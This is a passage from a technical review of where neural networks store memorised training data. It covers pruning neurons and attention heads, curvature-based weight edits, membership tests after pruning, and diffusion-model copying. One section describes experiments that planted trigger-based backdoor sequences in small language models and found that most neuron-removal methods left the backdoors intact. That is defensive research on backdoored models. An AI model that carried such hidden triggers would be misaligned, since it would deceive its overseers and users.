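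The scores also leave it unclear how training without labels changes memorisation. In Wang and colleagues' ResNet-9 networks, most units in the self-supervised encoder responded more selectively to single images than to classes, whereas the later units in a network trained with labels mostly responded to classes. *Captured by Captions* (2025) compared vision transformers and found that, in the later layers, the one trained with labels had the highest UnitMem, followed by CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions, and then the self-supervised model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, calls the location of memorisation inconclusive because it varies with the task and the architecture.

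Wang and colleagues also deleted 10% of the units in a ResNet-9 encoder trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the accuracy of simple classifiers trained on the encoder's output for three image collections.

| Units deleted | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 78.2% | 69.1% |
| Lowest UnitMem | 62.6% | 72.3% | 59.3% |
| Random | 56.8% | 67.1% | 53.9% |
| Highest UnitMem | 49.2% | 61.3% | 47.3% |

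Deleting the units with the highest scores reduced the encoder's accuracy the most, even on datasets it had not trained on. These units are therefore not a separable subset, because the encoder's general ability depends on them more than on random units. It is still unknown whether they are a necessary subset, because these experiments measured accuracy after the deletions but not how much the encoder still memorised.

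## Removing neurons and attention heads from language models

Testers can check whether a deletion removed memorised data more easily in language models than in image encoders, because they can see whether the model still recites a training text after they remove some neurons or attention heads. Showing that the weights no longer store the text is harder, and most researchers have tested only recitation.

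### Finding the neurons that hold a text

In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024) built two benchmarks to test methods that search for the neurons storing a memorised text. For the injection benchmark, they trained only a small random set of neurons, with the rest of the model frozen, until the model had memorised a new text. They then counted how many of those neurons each of five search methods found. For the deletion benchmark, they took texts that models had memorised in ordinary training, switched off the neurons each method picked, and measured how much of the text the model could still produce.

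The two benchmarks ranked the five methods in much the same order, and methods borrowed from pruning did well on both. But Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025), summarising the results in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, note that removing the neurons identified for one sequence often affected the model's memory of others. The injection benchmark shows that these methods can find a concentrated memory where one exists, but it can't show that ordinary training, which updates every weight, produces such memories.

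In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) studied where GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model, stores whole memorised paragraphs. Memorisation was spread over several layers and components, but in the lower layers, memorised paragraphs had larger gradients than other paragraphs. One attention head in a low layer, which attended mostly to rare words, seemed especially involved. The researchers could make the model unlearn memorised paragraphs by training only the weights with the largest gradients.

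Successfully editing information at one place in a model is weak evidence that it was stored there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this for facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They located facts by causal tracing, which scrambles the model's input about a subject, restores the internal state at one layer, and measures how much the correct answer recovers. They then overwrote the facts by editing one layer at a time. The tracing results were not a useful guide to which layer was best to edit, and edits often worked in layers where tracing had found little. Even in the one version of the task where tracing did relate to success, the choice of layer predicted success far better. Changes in many places in a network can alter an answer, so stopping a model from reciting a text by altering some neurons does not show that the text was stored in them.

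Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) argue in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* that memorisation may not be confined to a subset of a model's parameters. They continued training Pythia models, a family of open language models, on data with chosen sequences inserted. The internal states that triggered recitation were distributed and encoded high-level features, and the continuation relied partly on general language ability. They also tested unlearning methods with altered prompts, such as ones that started at a different point in the text or used similar words. Models that had apparently forgotten a sequence often still produced it in response to these prompts. A deletion that stops one prompt from producing the text may therefore not stop another.

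### Why a damaged model recites less

Deleting neurons or attention heads can also stop a model from reciting memorised text by making it worse in general. Researchers usually check for this by measuring perplexity, the exponential of the model's average loss per token, which is higher when the model predicts text less well. A model that gives each actual next token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens.

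Exact recitation is much more fragile than fluency, because a single wrong token ends it. Suppose a model has to reproduce 32 tokens and its errors are independent. If it gets each token right 99% of the time, it reproduces the whole passage 72% of the time. That falls to 19% at 95% accuracy per token, and to 3% at 90%.

*Pruning as a Defense* tested unselective pruning, which ignores what the model has memorised. It deleted the smallest weights of Pythia models and counted how many of 5,000 training sequences the models still completed exactly. The table gives the averages for the largest model, Pythia-12B, over two runs that deleted 35% and 45% of the weights in the pruned part.

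| Part of the model pruned | Sequences recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2% | 7.42 |
| Every layer, equally | 1.6% | 8.06 |
| Whole model, smallest weights anywhere | 1.4% | 8.20 |
| Attention layers only | 0.8% | 10.79 |
| First quarter of the layers | 1.2% | 8.79 |
| Last quarter of the layers | 1.0% | 8.33 |

Pruning the attention layers reduced recitation most, but it also did the most general damage to the model. The researchers took this as a sign that attention layers store a lot of information, but the general damage explains the drop in recitation equally well. Pruning the first quarter of the layers and pruning the last quarter had similar effects on recitation, so there is no sign that either end holds most of the memorised text.

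The experiments lack a control that deletes random weights, and some of the measurements are unstable. The tables for lighter pruning show the unpruned 410-million-parameter model reproducing about 1.5% of sequences, while those for heavier pruning show 0.5% for the same unpruned model. The paper also recommends pruning as a defence against membership inference without running a membership test.

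### Removing redundant attention heads

In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) did include a random control. They gave every attention head in a model a switch, froze all the weights, and trained the switches to turn off as many heads as possible without raising the loss on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They did not use the memorised sequences in this training. They then prompted the model with the first 32 tokens of sequences it had memorised and counted how often it produced the next 32 exactly. For the control, they removed the same number of heads at random and averaged the results over five draws.

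| Model | Heads removed | Perplexity: intact | Chosen heads removed | Random heads removed | Sequences recited: intact | Chosen heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 729 of 1,200 | 10.08 | 9.16 | 146.82 | 5,540 | 473 | 330 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 396 of 1,024 | 7.56 | 7.32 | 18.30 | 20,000 | 2,875 | 4,326 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 374 of 1,024 | 6.90 | 6.73 | 17.20 | 20,000 | 3,500 | 4,751 |

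Removing the chosen heads cut recitation by 83% to 91% and slightly improved perplexity. Removing random heads cut recitation by similar amounts but badly damaged the models' fluency. When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro repeated the procedure with LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it selected a different set of heads, and removing those also cut recitation. They conclude that memorisation is distributed across the attention heads.

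The LAMBADA results call for some caution because the random-removal counts for GPT-2-XL are identical to those in the WikiText experiment, although the researchers removed 558 heads in one case and 729 in the other. One set of figures is probably a copying error.

The lower perplexity also has limited meaning, because the researchers trained the switches on Wikipedia articles and measured perplexity on other Wikipedia articles. A model specialised for Wikipedia might predict ordinary web pages less well, and the sequences that GPT-2-XL had memorised came from web pages. Worse prediction of web pages would reduce recitation even if the removed heads had stored no particular sequences.

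Another measurement partly addresses this objection. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro recorded the gap between the raw scores of the model's top two choices for the next token, which indicates its confidence in the top choice. In GPT-2-XL, removing the heads halved the gap on memorised sequences, from 7.68 to 3.86, but lowered it only from 2.02 to 1.76 on other sequences from the training data, so the loss of confidence was mostly specific to memorised text.

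After the removal, GPT-2-XL and Pythia-2.8B were still about twice as confident on memorised sequences as on the others. A count of exact recitations would suggest that over 85% of the memorised sequences had gone, but a tester could still pick out many of them by measuring confidence. Both groups of sequences were in the training data, so this is not a membership test, but a membership test relies on the same kind of difference in confidence.

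### Early and late layers

Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, switched off attention one layer at a time by making each token in that layer attend only to itself. This cuts the token off from the rest of the text but keeps the layer's other computations running. They did this to Pythia and GPT-Neo models and tested how much the models recited and how well they performed on five benchmarks.

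In GPT-Neo 1.3B, bypassing attention in one of the last six or so layers sharply reduced recitation and barely lowered benchmark scores. Bypassing it in the early layers ended recitation, but the model also produced incoherent text and scored no better than chance on the benchmarks. Menta and colleagues conclude that attention in the deeper layers is mainly responsible for memorisation.

The experiment cannot rule out that the early layers also hold memorised text, because it cannot separate that from their general role in producing language. Stoehr and colleagues' evidence pointed to the lower layers of a model from the same family. In the larger Pythia models, bypassing a single late layer reduced recitation less. Menta and colleagues suggest that bypassing several layers at once might work better in these models, which would fit with larger models spreading memorised text over more layers.

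### Removal that works on one kind of memorised text and fails on another

Chang and colleagues' five search methods give very different results depending on what the model has memorised. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, tested the methods on small models trained on Wikipedia text and on number sequences. They planted "noise" sequences in the training data, in which they changed individual tokens at random, and "backdoor" sequences, in which a trigger was followed by a single repeated token.

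On the Wikipedia models, all five methods cut the share of noise sequences that the model reproduced from 13% to zero, while perplexity rose from 56.9 to between 57.3 and 69.9, depending on the method. None of the five removed any of the backdoors from these models. On the models trained on number sequences, three of the five removed almost all the backdoors with little loss of accuracy.

A likely explanation is that a backdoor is closer to a rule than to a memorised text. Every backdoor sequence trains the model to give the same response to a trigger, and the models needed fewer passes over the data to learn backdoors than to memorise noise. Many neurons could implement such a rule, so deleting a few would leave it working. BalancedSubnet, which searches for individual weights instead of neurons, removed both backdoors and memorised noise from the Wikipedia models.

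In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, Zhang, Shang and Li (2026) reran the comparison and got similar results. Four of the five methods again left all the backdoors in the Wikipedia model. The fifth, integrated gradients, removed them but raised perplexity from 58 to 103, though the 103 may be an error because it also appears in the results for another method. The researchers also tested three of the methods on text that Pythia models had memorised in ordinary training.

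| Method | Pythia-2.8B: recited | Perplexity | Pythia-6.9B: recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 21.8 | 89.3% | 19.5 |
| Hard Concrete | 44.6% | 21.4 | 87.6% | 17.6 |
| Slimming | 14.5% | 23.4 | 33.5% | 18.9 |
| Activations | 14.5% | 24.4 | 30.3% | 18.3 |
| Gated steering (no removal) | 6.9% | 28.3 | 7.0% | 29.2 |

Slimming and Hard Concrete learn which neurons matter for a text by training a switch for each one, and the activations method picks the most active neurons. Removing neurons left the larger model reciting about a third or more of the sequences. It recited fewest with Zhang and colleagues' own method, gated steering, which monitors the model's internal state at a single layer as it generates text and shifts that state when it crosses a threshold along a chosen direction. Gated steering doesn't change the weights, so whatever they store about the training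 texts is still there for an auditor with access to them, even if the model's output no longer shows a memorised text.

Counting only exact recitations also misses text that the model reproduces in slightly different words. At the mildest setting on Pythia-2.8B, steering cut exact recitations from 53.5% to 24.8%, but the share of outputs close in meaning to the original without matching it exactly rose from 30.7% to 35.6%. Stronger steering reduced both.

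### Testing membership after the removal

Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Prune the Leaky Neurons*, tested more than recitation by running membership tests on a pruned language model. They fine-tuned five open models, each on 5,000 records containing personal information. The records came from European human rights cases, Yelp reviews, or ai4privacy, a collection of synthetic texts with labelled names and other identifiers. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains an adapter, a set of small matrices that adds a correction to them.

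To find the neurons that hold personal information, they trained a second adapter on the same records with made-up or blanked-out identifiers. The resulting reference model had learned the subject matter but not the real names. They took up to 100 records whose names the first model leaked. For each, they measured the distance between the first model's internal representation of the record and the reference model's representation of the same record with a label such as "first name" in place of each identifier.

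They then used integrated gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to that distance. This method averages a neuron's gradient as its activity rises from zero to its actual level, then multiplies the average by that level. They repeated the calculation after replacing the names in the first model's input with labels, and favoured neurons that contributed much more when the real names were present. They then set the outputs of the highest-ranked neurons to zero, without retraining. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers.

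In the test for leaked names, a tester hides a name in a training record and checks which of 50 candidates the model rates most likely. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. On Gemma-2-2B, trained on ai4privacy, the test identified the right name in 40.9% of records before pruning. Removing the chosen 3.2% of neurons lowered this to 5.0%, and removing a random 3.2% lowered it to 15.0%.

For the membership test, they used 1,000 training records from the same model and data set and 1,000 records from outside the training set. Each record's score is its loss under the model before fine-tuning minus its loss under the fine-tuned model, so a record that fine-tuning made much easier to predict looks like a member. The table gives the results, with perplexity relative to the unpruned model.

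| Neurons removed | AUC | Members found at a 1% false positive rate | Perplexity on new records | Perplexity on training records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.952 | 44.7% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random 0.8% | 0.932 | 31.6% | 0.99 | 1.19 |
| Random 1.6% | 0.922 | 23.4% | 1.15 | 1.49 |
| Random 3.2% | 0.873 | 17.5% | 1.10 | 1.78 |
| Chosen 0.8% | 0.827 | 11.0% | 0.81 | 1.64 |
| Chosen 1.6% | 0.784 | 9.5% | 0.86 | 1.93 |
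| Chosen 3.2% | 0.725 | 5.7% | 1.04 | 2.62 |

The chosen neurons clearly matter more than random ones, since removing the chosen 0.8% weakened the test more than removing a random 3.2%. General damage to the model cannot explain this, because the model became better at predicting new records. The perplexity gap between training records and new ones narrowed because training records became harder to predict, while new ones stayed about the same.

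An older method that Shaaban and Elmahallawy adapted for comparison lowered the membership test's AUC to between 0.54 and 0.60, close to random guessing, but severely damaged text prediction, raising perplexity on new records at least 258-fold. When a model can't predict any text, the test can't use its predictions to tell training records from new ones.

After 3.2% of the neurons were removed, the membership test still had an AUC of 0.725 and identified 5.7% of members, compared with 1% for guessing. The remaining neurons therefore still held usable membership information. The name test result had fallen to 5.0%, not far above chance, so the removal eliminated almost all of the memorisation measured by that test but left a good part of the kind measured by the membership test.

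The random removals also suggest that membership information is spread across many neurons. Deleting a random 3.2% of neurons cut the share of members found from 44.7% to 17.5%. If only a few neurons held the information, a random deletion of that size would usually miss most of them. Perplexity rose by 78% on training records and by only 10% on new ones, so the close fit to the training records seems to depend on many neurons at once.

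Names evidently account for only part of the membership signal. Shaaban and Elmahallawy ran the same membership test on models trained on the records without the real names. The AUC was 0.772 for the reference model and 0.861 for a model trained only on records with blanked-out names. Pruning lowered the AUC below both figures, so the removed neurons must have stored information about more than names.

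### How specific the removed neurons are

Shaaban and Elmahallawy chose the neurons using one set of records and tested the removal on 301 others. Removing 1.6% of the neurons, chosen using only ten leaked records, cut the success of the name test on Gemma-2-2B from 40.9% to 12.6%, compared with 8.6% when they used 100 records. Neurons that matter for ten people's names therefore matter for most of the others, unlike the per-image neurons that Maini and colleagues found in image classifiers.

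The set of neurons chosen from 50 records and the set chosen from 100 had only about half their members in common, yet removing either set protected names almost equally well. Evidently, several different small groups can serve the same purpose, as with the two sets of redundant attention heads.

The neurons were specific to the type of information. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing 1,000 neurons chosen for people's names cut the score on the name test from 12.0% to 5.3%. Scores on the equivalent tests fell only from 33.9% to 33.6% for names of organisations and from 15.5% to 13.3% for locations. Covering everything the model had memorised would therefore take a larger set of neurons.

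Even 3.2% of the neurons is a lot for an auditor. In Gemma-2-2B, that is 9,372 neurons with 2,304 outgoing weights each, or about 22 million weights, whose exact Hessian would have over 460 trillion entries. The experiment did not test whether those weights alone would support a membership test. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, a smaller subset is sufficient by design because only the adapter was trained on the records. Pretraining changes every weight, so it does not provide such a subset by design.

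All the membership figures come from one model, one data set and one random draw of neurons for each control. The test also uses only the model's outputs and a single reference model. LiRA or a white-box test might detect more of the remaining membership signal.

The positions of the chosen neurons are also relevant to the disagreement about early and late layers. In two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, these neurons were spread unevenly over all 32 layers. With ai4privacy, 57% of them in Mistral and 74% in Llama were in the first 16 layers. With the court cases, 78% and 67% were in the last 16. Because the distribution changed with the data set, an auditor could not use the model's design alone to decide which layers to examine.

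## Memorisation as directions in weight space

Deleting weights, neurons or attention heads one at a time can make memorised data look more spread out than it is. If a memorised record depends on one particular combination of a million weights, each weight holds only a tiny part of the memory, so ranking combinations of weights might find it where ranking single weights will not.

Suppose again that a model has two weights, w₁ = 5 and w₂ = 3, and that its general ability depends on their sum, while its memory of one training record depends on their difference. Of its 1,000 training records, 999 have a loss of (w₁ + w₂ − 8)² and the memorised one has a loss of 25(w₁ − w₂ − 2)², so every loss is zero. The loss averaged over all the records has the same curvature in each weight, 2.05, so comparing the weights individually doesn't show where the memorised record is stored. The table shows the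 curvature when the weights move together or in opposite directions.

| Movement of the weights | Curvature for an ordinary record | Curvature for the memorised record | Average over all 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both up equally | 4 | 0 | 4.0 |
| One up, the other down equally | 0 | 100 | 0.1 |

The memorised record has by far the sharpest loss, meaning that a small change to the weights along the direction that stores it raises its loss steeply. No other record's loss curves in that direction, so averaging over all 1,000 records divides the curvature by 1,000. This makes the direction the flattest on average.

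Earlier research focused on single examples. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, measured how sharply the loss curves around each training image, averaged over training. The images with the highest curvature tended to be mislabelled, unusual or in conflict with others, and the scores agreed closely with Feldman and Zhang's leave-one-out estimates. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) relates this measure theoretically to memorisation and differential privacy. Both papers vary the input and hold the weights fixed, so their measure can identify memorised examples but not the weights that store them.

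### Splitting a weight matrix by curvature

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for flat directions in the weights of real models. They approximated the Hessian layer by layer with K-FAC, which some membership tests also use.

A weight that connects input j to output i has the gradient gᵢaⱼ, where aⱼ is the incoming activation and gᵢ is the gradient at the output. The curvature entry for two weights is roughly the average of the product of their gradients, gᵢaⱼ · gₖaₗ. K-FAC replaces this with the average of gᵢgₖ multiplied by the average of aⱼaₗ, which is accurate if activations and gradients vary independently. K-FAC therefore needs only two small matrices, one for the inputs and one for the outputs. For a weight matrix with 4,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, these have 116 million entries in total, compared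 with 1,600 trillion in the exact Hessian.

Each of the two matrices has eigenvectors, the separate directions in which the activations or gradients vary, and each eigenvector has an eigenvalue that measures how strongly they vary in that direction. Pairing a gradient eigenvector with an activation eigenvector gives a component, which is a matrix the same size as the weight matrix. The component's curvature is the product of the two eigenvalues. There are as many components as weights, and the weight matrix is a weighted sum of them, so splitting the weights this way loses no information.

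Merullo and colleagues then rank the components by curvature and keep the highest until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature. Suppose the gradient eigenvalues are 8 and 2 and the activation eigenvalues are 6 and 4. The four components have curvatures of 48, 32, 12 and 8, which add up to 100. To keep at least 60%, the method keeps the first two and deletes the others. This resembles Optimal Brain Damage, but it removes combinations of weights, so nearly every weight changes and few become exactly zero.

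They applied the method to OLMo-2, a family of language models with public training data, using about 20 million tokens of text to estimate the curvature. Before deleting anything, they compared how strongly memorised and ordinary passages activated the directions entering the fully connected part of layer 22. Memorised passages activated the flattest half of the directions 23% more strongly than ordinary passages did, while ordinary passages activated the sharpest tenth 26% more strongly than memorised ones did. Ordinary text also activates the flat directions, so these are differences of degree.

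### BalancedSubnet, a mask over single weights

Merullo and colleagues compared their edit with BalancedSubnet, a method Sakarvadia and colleagues designed to learn which individual weights to delete. It gives every weight a random initial score, then repeatedly switches off the highest-scoring weights, runs the model and adjusts the scores, without changing the weights' underlying values. An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so the method calculates one as if the switch could vary continuously.

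The scores change so as to lower a combined objective, for example

0.7 × (loss on ordinary text) − 0.3 × (loss on memorised text).

Suppose a mask raises the loss on memorised text by 5 and the loss on ordinary text by 0.2. The objective changes by 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 5 = −1.36, which is an improvement because the method minimises it. If another mask raises the loss on memorised text by the same amount but the loss on ordinary text by 2.5, the objective rises by 0.25 and the method rejects the mask. On Pythia-6.9B, BalancedSubnet cut the share of memorised sequences that the model recited from 89.3% to 6.5%, while perplexity rose from 19.5 to 22.7. A version without the term for ordinary text cut recitation to 3.2% but raised perplexity to 29.4.

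BalancedSubnet removed between about 2% and 10% of the weights in the Pythia models. In a model with 6.9 billion weights, even 2% is about 140 million. We would expect such a large number if the memorised text lay along combinations of weights, because a mask can only switch off whole weights, but we would also expect it if the text were spread across many individual weights.

### Removing the flat components

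Merullo and colleagues edited layers 23 to 25 of the 32 in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, keeping 60% of the curvature in two of each layer's three fully connected matrices. They tested the model on web passages from its training data that it had recited exactly before the edit, with 64-token prompts and 48-token continuations. They used half of these passages to train BalancedSubnet and tune their own edit, and the other half for testing. They also tested the model on 512 historical quotes that neither method had used, where it had to supply the last eight tokens. The table includes a smaller OLMo-2 and a simpler edit based on singular values, which rank a matrix's components by how strongly they amplify inputs and can be computed without data.

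| Model | Edit | Web passages recited | Quotes recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | none | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| | BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| | curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| | singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| 1 billion | none | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.2 |
| | BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.4 |
| | curvature | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.5 |
| | singular values | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.9 |

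BalancedSubnet suppressed recitation well on passages like those it had trained on, but much less well on quotes. The curvature edit suppressed recitation of both. General damage to the model can't explain the whole difference, because BalancedSubnet raised the larger model's perplexity slightly more and still left it reciting 60% of the quotes. The comparison may not show BalancedSubnet at its best, because Merullo and colleagues tuned it themselves and settled on deleting 0.15% of the weights, far fewer than Sakarvadia and colleagues had deleted.

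The singular-value edit did almost as well as the curvature edit on the larger model, which weakens the case that curvature is essential. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the two rankings may largely match if a trained matrix most strongly amplifies the inputs it receives most often, but they did not test this directly. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage on the smaller model's quotes.

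It also did better than the singular-value edit on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet with 10% wrong labels. Editing the fully connected matrices in the first and last of the network's 12 layers cut the share of wrong labels it reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%. The network then gave the true label for 66.5% of the mislabelled images, compared with 58.9% after the singular-value edit, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Networks trained with a heavier penalty on large weights separated memorised from ordinary images more clearly, so the result depends partly on how the network was trained.

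The curvature edit does not need a list of memorised passages, but Merullo and colleagues used one to choose which layers to edit. They do not claim to have removed the memories completely, and expect some to return with further training. When the prompt began at a different point in a passage, the average length of text that matched the original rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. With BalancedSubnet, it also rose, from 4.6 to 9.8.

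After editing with BalancedSubnet, the model often responded to memorised prompts by repeating the word "measure" over and over. It did this less often after ordinary prompts, so a membership tester could use the repetition as evidence that a passage was in the training data, even though the model no longer recited it. Merullo and colleagues did not run a membership test on any of the edited models.

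### The cost to arithmetic and facts

Perplexity was little help in identifying which abilities the curvature edit had damaged. After the edit, the larger model's scores were 95% to 106% of the originals on logical reasoning and 93% to 99% on questions that came with a source text. They were only 74% to 86% on closed-book questions, where the model had to recall the facts itself, and 66% to 74% on mathematics. The table gives some of the scores.

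| Test | Unedited | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
| Trivia with a source text | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| Trivia without a source text | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| School mathematics problems | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |

In one mathematics problem, about the number of sheep in three cities, the edited model reasoned word for word as the original had. It correctly set up the total as 20 + 80 + 160 but miscalculated the sum as 220 instead of 260. Among facts, the edit reduced accuracy most on rare ones. Accuracy on questions about who heads a company fell by 78% relative to the original model, while accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, barely changed.

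Removing the flat components also removes arithmetic and rare facts, which most people would want to keep, so these components do not hold only memorised data. How serious this is depends on whether the lost abilities were themselves memorised. If the model had memorised particular sums, losing them is part of removing memorised data. But if it calculates with precise mechanisms that few training texts require, the edit has removed a general skill because it was rarely used. Merullo and colleagues could not tell which explanation is right. The results on facts suggest that curvature ranks components largely by how many training texts use them, which would place rare skills close to memorised passages in the ranking.

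An auditor who is short of computing resources and looking for traces of single records would do better to keep the flat directions than the sharpest ones. The sharpest directions preserve most of a model's abilities, but keeping only these in three layers of OLMo-2 removed nearly all recitation of the web passages. The inverse Hessian in membership tests also gives the most weight to the flat directions. These are harder to use, because K-FAC's estimates of the smallest curvatures can be numerically unstable.

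### How clean the separation is

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, checked the idea without K-FAC by calculating the exact Fisher information matrix, which K-FAC approximates, for each layer of a small ResNet-20. They added 500 images of random noise with random labels to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The network could fit these added images only by memorising them.

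Keeping only the 45 or so sharpest directions in the first layer left the network's accuracy on ordinary images almost unchanged, but it classified fewer than 30% of the noise images correctly. In the last layer, keeping more directions raised accuracy on both kinds of image together, so no choice of directions separated them. The part of the network an auditor examines therefore matters even when the auditor examines directions instead of single weights.

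The data used to measure curvature mattered too. In a second network, Bernstein and colleagues gave 10% of the training images wrong labels. When they calculated curvature from only the correctly labelled images, the sharpest directions across the whole network were mostly used for the real task. When they included the mislabelled images, the sharpest directions were used for both the real task and memorisation, and the two were separate only in some layers. An auditor who did not know which images were mislabelled could not exclude them from the calculation.

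Bernstein and colleagues also calculated the matrix for one training image at a time and removed that matrix's sharpest directions from the network. After they removed nine directions for a mislabelled image, the network still reproduced 99.8% of the wrong labels in the whole mislabelled set, and test accuracy fell from 73.4% to 72.4%. Mislabelled images therefore mostly have their own directions. Maini and colleagues similarly found that different images depend on different neurons. The noise images shared more directions, since removing nine for one of them cut accuracy on the whole noise set from 100% to 75.6%. The method would return directions for any image, so, like the search for an image's neurons, it cannot test whether an image was in the training set.

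A simple linear model in the same paper helps to explain both the separation and its cost. Each record has r useful features and d random "barcode" features, which say nothing about the correct answer but help to identify the record. Some training labels are wrong, and the model uses the barcodes to fit them. Deleting the barcode weights after training lowers the average error on new records by

(variance of the label noise) × d / (n − r − d − 1),

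where n is the number of training records. With 1,000 records, 10 useful features and 100 barcode features, the error falls by 11% of the noise variance. With 10,000 records it falls by only 1%, because the model has less chance of finding accidental links between barcodes and wrong labels.

This calculation assumes that one can tell barcode directions from useful ones. If each barcode feature has a variance of 1, a useful feature stands out only if its variance exceeds 1 + √(d/(n − r)), which is 1.32 in the example with 1,000 records. If its variance is lower, the flat directions mix useful and barcode features, and deleting them removes some of each. A similar mixture could explain why the OLMo-2 edit damaged arithmetic, although a linear model is very different from a language model.

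Developers have also started to use flat directions to add information. *CrispEdit* (2026) confines edits to low-curvature directions to preserve a language model's existing abilities, and *CurvDelta* (2026) uses such directions for both learning and unlearning. Under the K-FAC approximation, a *CurvDelta* change to one weight matrix raises the loss on the text to be preserved by at most ½κ times the squared size of the change, where κ is the largest curvature allowed. If κ is 0.01 and the change has size 1, the loss rises by at most 0.005. The same reasoning suggests why ordinary training could store individual records in flat directions with little effect on everything else.

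### Curvature of a whole model and of single images

Researchers studying diffusion models have returned to curvature with respect to the image. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to detect memorisation without generating thousands of images and comparing them with the training set. They trained models on between 128 and 10,240 pictures of faces or ImageNet objects and measured how sharply the loss curved as the pixels changed. The matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixels is small, with about a million entries for a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels, but it does not show which weights store the image.

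The average curvature over the training images rose along with the share of generated images that were copies, although it began rising before the copying did. Comparing the curvature of training images with that of new ones gave a better warning. The two averages moved together at first and separated at about the time copying began to accelerate. The loss on new images kept falling throughout, so it gave no warning. Sule and colleagues propose stopping training when the gap in curvature grows too large, but on ImageNet the gap peaked only after most of the models were already copying heavily.

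Curvature was much less useful for single images. When the model began copying training images, those it copied had higher curvature than the others. Once it was copying every training image, curvature did not predict how often it reproduced each one. An auditor could therefore use average curvature to judge whether a model had memorised its training data, but could not use the curvature of individual records to rank them by risk.

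Sule and colleagues then defined a leave-one-out score for diffusion models, which compares how likely the model is to generate an image with and without that image in the training set. Under several assumptions, they proved a bound on this score that depends on the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the training set and its curvature in a model that never trained on it. To test this, they retrained models without the ten most-copied images. The curvature roughly followed the effect of leaving the images out, except when the models overfitted heavily. This version of the curvature measure also no longer saves computation, because it needs a model trained without the image.

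Curvature measured while the model generates an image may work better for single cases. In *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Generative Models via Sharpness of Probability Landscapes*, Jeon, Kim and No (2024) measured how sharply the model's probability peaks around an image, and developed a version of this measure that can warn of memorisation at the start of generation. *TACO* (2026) reports that the curvature for memorised images rises steeply near the end of generation, and uses this to find which parts of an image the model has copied.

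## Diffusion models: the dispute over whether memorised images sit in a few neurons

Curvature and gradient tests can show that a diffusion model has memorised images, but not which weights are responsible. In 2024, two groups reported finding those weights in Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model with about 800 million parameters. Both groups stopped the model from copying training images by switching off a small number of neurons or weights. Two years later, a team including all five members of one of those groups showed that the images were still in the model.

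### How a prompt brings back a training image

A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of about 50 steps. A network called a U-Net predicts the noise to remove. Before the first step, a separate text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding, which in Stable Diffusion v1.4 has 768 numbers for each of 77 tokens.

The embedding enters the U-Net through cross-attention layers, where each region of the image produces a query and each token of the prompt produces a key and a value. A region receives more of a token's value when its query matches that token's key more closely. Each value is its token's embedding multiplied by a weight matrix, so it depends only on the prompt.

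A diffusion model normally produces a different image from the same prompt for each random start, but with a memorised prompt, usually a caption from the training data, it produces almost the same image every time. Most of the experiments use 500 such captions. For 112 of them, Stable Diffusion v1.4 copies the whole training image, and for the other 388 it copies only part, such as the background or layout. Researchers measure copying with SSCD, a similarity score from a network trained to detect copied images, and usually count a score above 0.7 as a copy.

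### NeMo: searching for the neurons behind one caption

Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, searched only the seven cross-attention value layers in the first half and the middle of the U-Net, because switching off later value layers hardly affected copying. They define a neuron as one output of a value layer, with 768 incoming weights.

Their method, NeMo, measures copying quickly by running only the first denoising step from ten random starts and comparing the changes the model makes to the noise. With a memorised caption these changes look alike, because the model is already moving towards one particular image. NeMo counts a caption as memorised if the similarity exceeds 0.428, one standard deviation above the average for 50,000 other captions.

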